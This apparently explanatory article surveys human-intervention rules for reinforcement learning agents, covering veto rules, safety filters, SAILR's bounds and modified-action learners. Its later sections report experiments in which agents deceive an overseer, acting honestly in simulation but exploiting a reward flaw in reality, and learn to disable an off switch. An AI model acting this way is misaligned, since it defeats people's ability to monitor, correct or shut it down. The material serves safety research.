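# When simple human-intervention rules improve or match reinforcement learning agents' outcomes

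## What is a human-intervention rule for a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A human-intervention rule specifies when to block the agent's proposed action and what to do instead. The rule may be unwritten, as it usually is when a safety driver grabs the wheel of a self-driving car, or written, such as a few lines of code that prevent the car from accelerating when the car ahead is too close.

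People usually add such a rule for safety, but it also changes how much reward the agent collects. Reward can rise when the rule blocks bad moves and fall when it blocks good ones, so the overall effect is not obvious. Blocking moves during training also changes what the agent learns.

### How an agent acts and how its score adds up

At each step the agent observes a state (for a car: its speed, its lane, the distances to other vehicles), picks an action such as braking or changing lane, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

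G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its face value.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definitions of three other common quantities. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect from state s if it takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a car is closing on a truck, and under its policy it brakes with probability 0.8 and accelerates with probability 0.2. If the Q-value is 23 for braking and 8 for accelerating, the value of the state is 0.8 × 23 + 0.2 × 8 = 20. The advantage is therefore +3 for braking and −12 for accelerating.

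During training, the agent keeps updating its policy based on what happens. It also tries actions that look inferior, because it cannot learn about actions it never takes. After training, developers usually freeze the policy, and the agent acts without learning further. An intervention during training therefore changes both what happens immediately and the experience the agent learns from. Once the policy is frozen, an intervention has only the immediate effect.

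### The four parts of a rule

An intervention rule consists of a quantity to monitor, a threshold, a replacement action, and a decision about what to tell the agent. A driving rule from Ford has all four. Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car on a three-lane highway and checked each proposed action before it took effect. The monitored quantity is the gap to another vehicle, minus the closing speed multiplied by a minimum time to collision. The threshold is a minimum gap in metres. When the quantity falls below the threshold and the car is faster than the one ahead, the program replaces the agent's choice of speed with "maintain", "brake" or "hard brake", depending on how soon the two would collide.

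Suppose the minimum time is 2 seconds and the minimum gap is 10 metres. A car 18 metres behind a truck and closing at 5 metres per second scores 18 − 2 × 5 = 8, which is below the minimum of 10, so the rule fires. At a closing speed of 3 metres per second, the car scores 12 and the agent's action goes through.

Replacement actions need not be as sensible as braking. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes rules that substitute a random safe action or a fail-safe controller's output from rules that substitute the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. It treats separately the method of masking, in which the agent can choose only from permitted actions and so never has to be overruled.

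The part of an intervention rule most easily overlooked is what to tell the agent when the rule overrides it. Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate and the rule brakes instead. The training program can record "accelerate" with the good results of braking, without telling the agent about the override. It can make the same record but subtract a penalty. It can record "brake", the action actually taken, with its real result. Or it can store both a penalty for the proposal and an accurate record of the braking, as the Ford program does.

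Krasowski and colleagues compared these choices on a simulated quadrotor, with a program that verifies safety as the overseer. They tested five learning algorithms with ten seeds each (a seed is the number that initialises a training run's random choices). The penalty version earned the most reward, more than the average of the same algorithms unassisted. It also had the lowest intervention rate, meaning the share of steps on which the rule altered the action. When the rule substituted random safe actions, learning from the replaced action lowered performance. This was one small control task, but it shows that two rules with the same trigger and replacement can produce different agents.

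### Veto, takeover and advice

A veto blocks one proposed action, and the agent regains control at the next step. In a takeover, the overseer keeps control for several steps. Q-values suit vetoes well because Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. That definition fits a takeover poorly, since the overseer also chooses the next several actions.

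Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, a study of robots that learn from people's corrections, write the combined behaviour of agent and overseer as a mixture:

π′(a) = g · π_h(a) + (1 − g) · π(a)

Here g is the probability that the overseer steps in given the recent history, π_h is the overseer's policy, and π is the agent's policy. Any score earned while the rule is active measures the mixture π′.

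An agent and its human overseer can also share control of a single action. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), on robot hands, describes a full takeover mode and a "copilot" mode in which the policy keeps primary control and the operator adds small corrections to its commands.

Advice changes the information the agent receives without overriding its actions. One example is penalizing an action without blocking it, which *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used as a baseline in its experiments on blocking in Atari games. Many rules both veto and advise, so an improvement under such a rule could come from either the veto or the advice.

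### Who or what intervenes

In this literature, the "human" overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule, a classifier trained to imitate a person, or a teacher policy (another agent whose actions stand in for an expert's). One experiment can use several of these. In the Atari work of Saunders and colleagues, a person decided which actions to block for about four and a half hours, and then a classifier trained on those decisions took over.

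Recent robotics work has also trained the overseer. The module in *UniIntervene* (2026) computes a risk score from the recent trend in estimated value and overrides the policy with a recovery sequence when the score crosses a threshold. A person takes over only when this does not resolve the problem. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the overseer keeps learning alongside the agent, so the intervention rule changes during training.

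A result with one overseer may not hold for another, and the best evidence for this comes from observing people. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight participants supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for 24 training runs in all. One common type of simulated overseer steps in when the robot's current action is worth much less than the best one available. The participants instead stepped in when the robot had gone several steps without progress. The robot's actions were about equally good when people intervened and when they did not, as measured using a separately trained reference policy.

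People's corrections were not especially good either. The actions they took during interventions implied, on average, a path to the goal 3.16 times as long as the best path, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30.1 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the takeover began.

The choice of simulated overseer changes which learning method looks best. One method that imitates corrections did comparatively well when the overseer reacted to single bad actions. Another, which only adds corrections to the agent's stored experience, did better with an overseer that intervened at random. Teegavarapu and colleagues tried three simulated overseers, and only the one that reacts to stalled progress produced the same ranking of six methods as four real participants did. Even that one resembles people only roughly, since on held-out data a person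 had intervened in just 17.5 percent of the cases where it predicted an intervention. A gain measured with a near-perfect teacher policy is therefore weak evidence that a person's interventions would produce the same gain.

### Three comparisons that look alike

"The rule improved the agent" can describe the outcome of three different experiments.

An experimenter can compare the scores of agents with and without the rule during training. This measures the agent and overseer together, and it is the right comparison when each crash during training matters.

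Alternatively, the experimenter trains one agent with the rule and one without it, then tests both without the rule, so the score reflects only what each agent has learned. A car whose rule always braked for it may never have learned to brake, so it could score very well during training but poorly in this test.

The experimenter can also take one trained agent and have it play with and without the rule. The agent is no longer learning, so any difference in expected score comes from the interventions themselves.

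Some published results do not fit neatly into one of these. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, kept the Ford gap rule and added a second, learned module that predicts future states and assigns a negative reward if one of them violates the gap. They trained three agents for 3,500 episodes each, one with both modules, one with only the gap rule and one with neither, and scored them every 100 episodes. The agent with both modules scored higher than the agent with only the gap rule. The researchers then froze two policies and ran them 3,000 times, and the one with the learned module had significantly fewer collisions.

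In their algorithm, the learned module only alters the reward and never replaces an action. A penalty cannot change a policy that has stopped learning, so the drop in collisions in this last test presumably came from training. They describe the test as an evaluation with and without the module, which sounds as if a finished agent played with and without a rule.

### Abel and colleagues' protocol program

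*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes human-intervention rules in general terms, as "protocol programs" that handle everything passing between an agent and its environment. The agent takes in a state and a reward and outputs an action. The protocol program has the same inputs and outputs, so it can take the agent's place, and it may consult both the agent and a human before sending an action to the environment. Neither the human nor the program needs information about how the agent works internally, so the same rule can oversee quite different learning algorithms.

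The human can alter the states, rewards or actions that pass through the program. Changing the states gives the agent a simplified view of its situation or a simulated world to practise in. Changing the rewards gives the agent advice. Intercepting the actions, which Abel and colleagues call action pruning, lets the human veto them.

Their example is a grid with a goal worth +1 and pits of lava worth −200. When the agent tries to step into lava, the program doesn't pass the action to the environment. Instead, it returns the agent's current square as the next state, with a reward of −200 or worse. The agent gets no signal that the action was blocked, so it can't distinguish the block from an ordinary move that leaves it in place and gives a penalty.

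Deciding what to prune is harder when the human knows only roughly what each action is worth. Abel and colleagues assume that the designer has estimates of the Q-values under the optimal policy, each off by at most β. Their rule prunes any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. The best action always survives because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high, so its estimate can't be more than 2β below the highest. Every surviving action is at most 4β worse than the best, because the rule allows a gap of 2β between the estimates and each estimate can be off by β.

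Abel and colleagues state this 4β bound for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single action. An agent that made a mistake of that size at every step could lose up to 4β/(1 − γ), which is 40β when γ is 0.9.

They tested pruning in two small experiments, both with a program as the overseer. One used Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, altered so that moving the paddle above a speed limit brought a large negative reward. The rule blocked any action that would exceed the limit. Over 16 trials of 400,000 actions, the unassisted agent's total return was around five times worse. A gap was expected, since the rule made the penalized actions impossible, and most of it arose early on. By the end, the unassisted agent had learned to avoid high speeds and the two scored nearly the same. The agents were compared during training, with the rule still on for the assisted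 agent, so the results are weak evidence of how that agent would have played alone.

The other experiment used pruning to speed up learning. In the Taxi problem, an agent must pick up a passenger on a 10 × 10 grid and take them to a destination. The rule blocked any attempt to drop the passenger off in the wrong place and subtracted 0.01 from the agent's reward for each attempt. This kept the agent out of a large set of pointless situations, rather than preventing a catastrophe. Both algorithms that Abel and colleagues tested collected more reward with pruning. The gain was large for R-MAX, which explores by assuming that anything it has not tried gives the maximum reward. Pruning left it much less to try, so it solved the task after a small number of episodes.

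The plan was for real people to supervise the agent only until a program could take over. In a small environment, a person has to block each catastrophic action only once, after which the program can look it up in a table. Larger environments have too many states for a table, so the person's decisions would train a classifier, which would take over once it passed a test on held-out cases. Abel and colleagues expected problems with this approach because the person might have to watch for a very long time, and the agent's behaviour shifts as it learns, so the classifier faces situations unlike those it was trained on. Some disasters also start well before the last action. For example, a fast, heavy car needs to brake long before it reaches an obstacle, so a veto at the final moment comes too late.

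## When can a veto raise an agent's score?

A veto raises the score when the replacement action leads to a higher return than the blocked action. For a single decision, that means comparing two Q-values. The comparison is harder over a whole episode because each veto also changes which states the agent reaches next. The performance difference lemma solves this by splitting the total effect into one contribution per decision.

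### From one veto to a whole episode

In the earlier example of the car closing on a truck, a rule could veto acceleration and brake instead. Each veto would gain 23 − 8 = 15 points. The rule would fire 20 percent of the time in this state, so the expected gain would be 3 points, raising the state's value from 20 to 23.

Now suppose the rule stays on for the whole episode. Write π for the unassisted agent's policy, π′ for the policy that results when the rule is on, and J for expected return. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the lemma for any two policies. In ordinary, unscaled returns it reads:

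J(π′) − J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The states sₜ and actions aₜ come from play with the rule on, while A is the advantage under the unassisted agent's policy. The formula follows from switching the rule on for the first decision only, then for the first two, and so on. Each extension changes one decision and leaves the unassisted agent to play out the rest of the episode. The average effect of that change is the advantage of the action taken, discounted by γᵗ. These effects add up to the full difference between having the rule on and having it off. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, works through the algebra one decision at a time.

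With a veto rule, most of this sum cancels, because the two policies act identically whenever the rule lets an action through. Let w(s) be the probability that the rule vetoes the agent's proposal in state s. Then:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · w(sₜ) · (Q(sₜ, replacement) − Q(sₜ, vetoed)) ]

For each state the agent visits with the rule on, the formula multiplies the chance of a veto by the value of the swap and discounts the result, then adds up the discounted results. If the rule vetoes several actions in the same state, Q(s, vetoed) is the average of their Q-values, weighted by how often the agent proposes each one.

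The Q-values here are those of the unassisted agent, so each one gives the return that would follow if the rule never fired again. Later vetoes are still counted, because each has its own term in the sum.

An experimenter may have recordings only of the unassisted agent. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, proves a version of the lemma that uses the states the unassisted agent visits, but the Q-values must then come from play with the rule on. Taking both the states and the Q-values from the unassisted agent gives only an approximation. Kakade and Langford analysed its error for a new policy that takes over each decision with probability α. The error shrinks with α², so the approximation is good for rare interventions and can be badly wrong for frequent ones.

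### What has to be true for the gain to be positive

A veto cannot help an agent that already plays optimally, because no replacement has a higher Q-value than the action the agent proposes. Every term in the sum is therefore zero or negative. A rule can help only if the agent makes mistakes in states it reaches and the rule vetoes those mistakes.

The replacement also has to be better than the vetoed action, though it need not be the best action available. Suppose the car's rule replaced acceleration with an emergency stop, and the stop had a Q-value of only 5 because the vehicle behind might hit the car. Each veto would then lose 3 points, even though accelerating was a mistake.

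The action an expert would choose can be a bad replacement too. An expert driver might pull out to overtake through a narrow gap and finish safely, but a weaker agent that regains control halfway through might crash. The value of a replacement action therefore depends on the agent that has to continue from there, so the relevant Q-value is that agent's, not the expert's.

A false alarm lowers the agent's score by the difference in value between the good action it blocks and the replacement. That difference is small on an empty road, where easing off the accelerator loses a second or two, but it could be very large halfway through an overtaking manoeuvre.

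Finally, the harm must still be avoidable when the rule fires. Once the heavy car in Abel and colleagues' paper is too close to the obstacle to stop, braking and accelerating have nearly equal Q-values, so a veto gains almost nothing. The same limit applies to the vetoes that Saunders and colleagues used in Atari games.

### Why a rarely firing rule needs high stakes

Without discounting, the change in return equals the expected number of vetoes per episode multiplied by the average value of a veto. Suppose a rule fires on one decision in 1,000 and an episode has 100 decisions. The rule fires about once every ten episodes, so each veto must add an average of 10 points to raise the average return by 1 point. If the average is half a point, the rule adds 0.05 points per episode, however accurate it is.

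This simple count can be far more informative than a general bound. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) uses the lemma to limit how much return a policy can lose when a program corrects its unsafe actions. The maximum loss is:

√2 · γ · ε · √δ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the size of the largest advantage of any action, and δ is a limit on how far the program shifts the agent's action probabilities in any state. The shift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

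Suppose γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 100 points. Suppose also that the largest advantage is 1 point, and that the program vetoes 1 percent of proposals in every state and redraws from the permitted actions. Then δ is about 0.01, and the bound allows a loss of about 1,400 points, which is 14 times the maximum score.

The veto formula gives a much tighter limit. With γ at 0.99, the discounted number of decisions is 100, so there is one veto per episode on average. Advantages lie between −1 and 1, so replacing one action, and therefore applying the rule, can raise or lower the expected return by at most 2 points.

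The published bound also requires a finite KL divergence. When a rule substitutes an action that the agent would never have chosen in that state, the divergence is infinite and the bound does not apply.

### A break-even example

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions per episode and 2 percent of them are errors. A rule catches 80 percent of the errors, and each catch saves 10 points. The rule also vetoes 5 percent of the good actions, and each false alarm lowers the score by 1 point.

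The agent makes 2 errors per episode, and the rule catches 1.6 of them, saving 16 points. It also interrupts 4.9 of the 98 good actions, losing 4.9 points. The net gain is 11.1 points per episode.

If the agent improves and the rule stays the same, the savings shrink while the cost of false alarms barely changes:

| Agent's error rate | Errors caught per episode | Points saved | Points lost to false alarms | Net change |
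|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | 40 | 4.75 | +35.25 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 16 | 4.90 | +11.10 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 8 | 4.95 | +3.05 |
| 0.5% | 0.4 | 4 | 4.98 | −0.98 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | −5.00 |

The rule breaks even when e × 0.8 × 10 = (1 − e) × 0.05 × 1, where e is the error rate. Solving for e gives 0.05/8.05, or about 0.62 percent. Below that rate, the agent scores higher without the rule.

Equivalently, the rule raises the average score if more than one veto in eleven blocks a real error, because each catch adds ten times as much to the score as a false alarm takes away. About one veto in four blocks a real error when the error rate is 2 percent, but only about one in 13 does when it is 0.5 percent. The total number of vetoes falls only from 6.5 to 5.4 per episode, so someone watching just the intervention rate could easily miss that the rule had become harmful.

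A stricter threshold lowers the error rate at which the rule breaks even. If it reduces false alarms to 1 percent of good actions but also reduces the share of errors caught to 50 percent, the gain at an error rate of 2 percent falls from 11.1 to about 9 points. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, the rule gains 1.5 points instead of losing about 1, and it breaks even at 0.2 percent. A threshold that suits an agent early in training may therefore be wrong for the same agent later.

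The example ignores discounting and treats every error as equally harmful, whereas real errors range from trivial to fatal. The 10 points and 1 point stand for differences in the unassisted agent's Q-values, averaged over the states the agent visits with the rule on. The example assumes that the error rate stays the same after a veto, although a veto could lead the agent into unfamiliar states where it makes more mistakes. It also assumes that every episode has 100 decisions, although preventing a crash often makes an episode longer and gives the agent more chances both to score and to err. Finally, it assumes that the rule is equally good at catching errors whatever the agent's skill. A better agent's remaining errors may be the subtle ones that the rule misses, which would raise the break-even point.

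Some experiments show gains early in training, while the agent still makes many mistakes. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the overseer is a shield, a program that uses a model of the environment to work out which actions are too risky. One test used a grid with slippery tiles, where agents received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into lava. Agents with a shield earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent eventually reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training. However, the veto formula covers only a fixed policy, and the shielded agents were learning while the shield was on.

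### SAILR: learning with a rule and then playing without it

A rule applied during training limits what the agent can try, so if it blocks part of the best strategy, the agent may never learn that strategy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) proved an upper bound on how much return the agent can lose this way once the rule is removed. In their algorithm, SAILR, the overseer is a program.

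SAILR's intervention rule requires a backup policy, such as "slow down until the robot stops", and an estimate of risk. Risk is roughly the probability of ending up in an unsafe state after taking an action and then following the backup policy. The rule takes the risk of the proposed action and subtracts the risk of using the backup policy immediately. This difference is an advantage measured in risk, so a positive value means the proposed action is riskier. If the difference exceeds a threshold η, the backup policy acts instead.

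For example, suppose accelerating carries a risk of 0.30, the backup policy carries a risk of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.2. The difference is 0.25, so the rule fires. In a nearly hopeless state, accelerating might carry a risk of 0.98 and the backup policy a risk of 0.95. The difference is only 0.03, so the rule does not fire, since the backup policy could hardly help. A rule that monitored the total risk would fire in both states.

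The performance difference lemma also explains why this trigger works. Here we apply it to risk instead of reward, and compare the assisted agent with the backup policy instead of with the unassisted agent. If the risk estimates are exact and the threshold is zero, no decision adds to the backup policy's risk on average, so the assisted agent is at least as safe overall as the backup policy.

The agent learns from an altered version of the task, which Wagener and colleagues call the surrogate problem. It is identical to the real task until the agent proposes an action that the rule blocks. The agent's episode then ends with a penalty, even though in the real environment the backup policy is steering the agent to safety. An ordinary learning algorithm can train the agent on this version to earn reward without triggering the rule.

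This works only if every state has at least one action the rule permits. In a counterexample from Wagener and colleagues, an agent can either take a route worth 0 or collect a reward of 1 and enter a state where the rule blocks every action. With a penalty of −1 and γ = 0.99, the second route is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 in the surrogate problem, so the agent learns to take it. Once the rule is removed, the agent continues to the unsafe state every time. SAILR's trigger avoids this whenever the threshold is zero or higher, because the action with the lowest estimated risk is never riskier than the backup policy.

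### How much return the rule can cost

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of −1, the main theorem reads:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · P(π*) + ε

Here π̂ is the policy learned with SAILR and then run without the rule, and π* is any other policy chosen for comparison. P(π*) is the probability that the rule would overrule π* at some point, averaged over episode lengths in a way that gives less weight to longer episodes. The last term, ε, is the optimisation error: how far the learned policy falls short of the best score in the surrogate problem. (It is unrelated to the ε in the safety-filter bound.)

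The proof compares scores in the real and surrogate problems. The comparison policy scores lower in the surrogate problem only when the rule overrules it. It then loses at most the future reward it would have earned, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), plus the penalty of 1. The learned policy's surrogate score is within ε of the best possible, and its real score is at least as high as its surrogate score. The gap is therefore at most (1 + 1/(1 − γ)) · P(π*) + ε. Wagener and colleagues round the multiplier up to 2/(1 − γ).

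With γ at 0.99, the maximum return is 100 and the multiplier is 200. If the rule would overrule the comparison policy with probability 1 percent, the learned policy can be worse than that policy by at most 2 points plus the optimisation error. The limit rises to 20 points at 10 percent and 100 points at 50 percent, where the bound is useless because no policy could lose more than 100 points. Using the unrounded multiplier of 101 roughly halves these limits.

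Even rare false alarms can weaken the guarantee considerably, because P(π*) is the chance of at least one intervention in an episode, which can be much larger than the intervention rate per decision. Suppose the rule has an independent 0.1 percent chance of overruling each of the comparison policy's decisions. If γ is 0.99, P(π*) is about 9 percent, and the bound allows a loss of 18 points.

The bound can also be applied to the central comparison, between an agent trained with a rule and the same agent trained without one. If π* is the policy the agent would have learned on its own, the theorem limits how much worse the agent trained with the rule can be. That agent may do better if the rule makes the task easier to learn, but the theorem doesn't predict any improvement or show when the rule has this effect.

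Wagener and colleagues identify two cases in which the rule-related part of the loss disappears. In the first, safety doesn't matter, so the designer can set the threshold high enough to switch the rule off. In the second, the comparison policy is perfectly safe and the rule uses the lowest achievable risk as its estimate, with a threshold of zero, so it never overrules that policy.

The theorem also bounds the probability that the learned policy becomes unsafe without the rule. The bound includes the term η/(1 − γ), because a small extra risk at each step adds up. Some of the experiments used thresholds η of 0.08 and 0.2 with γ at 0.99, which makes this term 8 and 20. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no useful safety guarantee at those settings. The evidence that the resulting policies were safe comes from the experiments.

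### What the SAILR experiments found

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the agents. They compared it with three methods designed to maximise reward while keeping safety violations below a limit. They tested the trained policies without SAILR's intervention rule.

In the first task, a point-shaped robot earned reward for moving quickly around a circle while staying between two walls. The backup policy slowed the robot to a stop. One version of SAILR estimated risk with a neural network, and two others simulated the backup policy using a model of the robot, one with the correct mass and one with half of it. Over ten seeds, all three versions committed fewer violations during training than the three alternatives, and had higher return and better safety afterward.

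These results relied on a risk measure that rose gradually as the robot approached a wall. When Wagener and colleagues counted only actual violations, only the version with the correct model combined high returns with safe training. With the wrong mass in the model, returns fell and violations accumulated during training. So the quality of the risk estimate affected the agent's score as well as its safety.

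In the second task, a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body between heights of 0.4 and 1. One intervention rule predicted the height one step ahead and ended the episode if the height would leave the range from 0.4 to 0.9. The other rule planned 16 steps ahead to find a safe sequence of actions. Over eight seeds, SAILR had far fewer violations during training than the three alternatives, and its return after training was comparable to that of one of them, constrained policy optimization.

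Agents trained with the simpler rule had no violations during training but were consistently unsafe once it was removed, so their training record was a poor guide to what they had learned. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left the agent with no permitted action in some states, as in the trap example. Agents trained with the planning rule were consistently safe after it was removed.

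The size of the penalty also involved a trade-off. Larger penalties for triggering the rule made the trained agents safer but lowered their returns.

These comparisons are good evidence that SAILR can compete with other safety methods. But they don't show that its rule raises an agent's return, because none of them includes the same PPO agent without a rule or safety constraint.

### Keeping the rule on after training

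In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) analyse an ideal overseer, a program that changes an agent's action only if the action could lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. They prove that an agent trained with this program can approach the return of the best policy that never fails, provided that the agent's learning algorithm converges and the program stays on after training. The agent doesn't need to know that the program exists.

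The theorem compares the agent with the best policy among those that never fail. A policy that accepts a small risk of failure for more reward could still score higher. The theorem also describes performance after enough training, so it doesn't show whether the rule speeds up learning.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate versions of the ideal program on a simulated car, with five seeds per method. Each program replaced vetoed actions with those of a learned fallback policy. The stricter program simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. Agents trained with it had no safety violations. The unassisted agent used the same learning algorithm, and its episodes ended whenever it broke a safety rule.

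In a task where the car drove past four pillars to a goal, the assisted agents' final returns matched or exceeded the unassisted agent's. In a task that rewarded driving quickly around a circle, agents with the stricter program learned faster and finished with significantly higher returns. Oh and colleagues suggest that the unassisted agent crashed many times because it tried to drive fast near the walls, and the program prevented such crashes. In the goal task, the shortest path often avoided the obstacles, so the program had fewer errors to prevent.

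The circle in that task lay inside the walls, so the highest-reward driving was also safe. In the point-robot task of Wagener and colleagues, the circle had a radius of 5, but the walls were only 2.5 from its centre on either side. The rule would have to override any policy that tried to follow the full circle, so SAILR's bound offers little assurance about performance relative to such a policy.

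## How does a learning agent respond to being overruled?

The veto formula treats the agent's policy as fixed, but interventions can change a learning agent's policy. An agent that is repeatedly overruled in one place may learn to avoid that place, or it may keep proposing the blocked action. Which it does depends on the learning algorithm and on what the training program records after each veto.

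*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a warehouse robot to illustrate how interruptions can teach an agent to avoid the more important task. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. With these interruptions, trying to fetch a box earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to deal with the rain.

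### Proposed and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe such cases as a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. It specifies the states, the actions, the rewards, the discount factor and the probability of each next state. Langlois and Everitt add a function:

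P_A(a | π, s)

P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The policy only proposes an action, which an overseer may replace. With no overseer, this probability is π(a | s). Under a veto rule that redraws from the permitted actions, it is zero for blocked actions and scaled up from π(a | s) for the others.

The function depends on the agent's whole policy, so it can also describe an overseer that checks how the agent would act in other situations before allowing an action. It covers accidents too, such as a damaged motor that no longer carries out some commands.

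In this model, the learning algorithm learns from the executed action rather than the one it proposed. Many real training programs work differently, which changes the results considerably.

### Four learners and two paths

Suppose an agent stands at a fork in a small gridworld. A short path leads through a gate to the goal in three moves, and a long path takes six. Each move subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 10, so without discounting the short path totals 7 points and the long path 4.

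Now a person stands at the gate and, half the time, replaces the agent's "forward" with "stop", which ends the episode with no further penalty. The short path then earns either 7 or −1, an average of 3. The long path is better only while the person is there.

Langlois and Everitt analyse several objectives that learning algorithms optimise. These objectives are equivalent when nobody modifies the agent's actions, but they can differ when somebody does.

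Under **reward maximisation**, a learner evaluates a whole policy by the total reward it earns with the overseer present. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variations of a policy and moving towards those that score well. In the example, such a learner takes the long path because it earns 4 rather than 3.

**Bellman optimality** is the objective behind Q-learning, which looks for Q-values that satisfy:

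Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. P_A does not appear in the equation, so the solution is the same with or without an overseer. At the gate, "forward" is worth 8 (the goal's reward minus 1 for each of the two remaining moves) and "stop" is worth 0. The maximum is 8, so Q-learning values the short path at −1 + 8 = 7 and takes it.

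The algorithm Sarsa uses the value of the next action instead of the maximum action value. When an overseer can overrule the agent, "next action" could mean either the action the agent would choose or the one the environment receives. The **virtual policy value** uses the agent's own choice. Here the agent would choose "forward", so virtual Sarsa also values the short path at 7.

The **empirical policy value** uses the action the environment receives, which is "stop" half the time at the gate. Empirical Sarsa therefore values the short path at −1 + ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 3 and takes the long one.

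Empirical Sarsa accounts for later interventions but not for one on the current action. For example, if the person moves to the fork and replaces half of the agent's attempts to enter the short path with "stop", an attempt earns 3.5 on average. But empirical Sarsa learns the value of entering the short path only from the times the agent enters it, so its estimate is 7 and the agent keeps trying.

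| Learner | Person at the gate | Person at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Long path, earns 4 | Long path, earns 4 |
| Q-learning | Short path, earns 3 | Short path, earns 3.5 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Short path, earns 3 | Short path, earns 3.5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Long path, earns 4 | Short path, earns 3.5 |

*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that ignoring what one knows about the override is generally suboptimal. In the table, an agent that ignores it loses up to a point per episode. But if the person leaves after training, an agent that learned the short path earns 7, and one that learned the long path earns 4.

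Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the Q-values the task would have without an overseer, as long as the environment keeps receiving every action in every state. The proof applies to algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action, not to neural networks.

Empirical Sarsa has a weaker guarantee because its equations may have no solution. In one counterexample, the overseer blocks an action only if the policy is certain to choose it. The action looks bad under that policy but looks best under any other, so no policy is consistent with the action values it produces.

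### What Langlois and Everitt's experiments found

Langlois and Everitt tested the four learners on small simulated tasks in which a program modified the learners' actions. In one task, the agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and ends up in the other place 10 percent of the time. Completing the work honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. When the agent reaches reality, the overseer first runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the overseer replaces the agent's real action with "abort", which earns −3.

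Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw both there and in the simulation. The overseer caught them, and this policy averages −2.6 under the task's rules. Empirical Sarsa anticipated the abort and chose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw freely, averaging 0.6. Evolution strategies found a policy that works honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality, averaging 2.7. An honest policy would average 1.8. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

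The agent that fooled its overseer therefore scored highest. Langlois and Everitt describe Q-learning and virtual Sarsa as arguably preferable here, despite their very low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. A high return under an intervention rule can mean that the agent has learned the task or that it has learned to circumvent the rule.

In another task, the overseer may stop the agent permanently on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press the button. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not, although some virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated between pressing it and not pressing it. Learners that account for overrides can have an incentive to avoid them.

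Ignoring overrides is not always safer, however. In a third task, the agent can earn a small reward by drinking whisky, after which random actions replace 90 percent of its choices. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. (Langlois and Everitt's figures give 15 runs per learner for the off-switch and whisky tasks, while their appendix gives 10.)

### Safe interruptibility and the on-policy explanation

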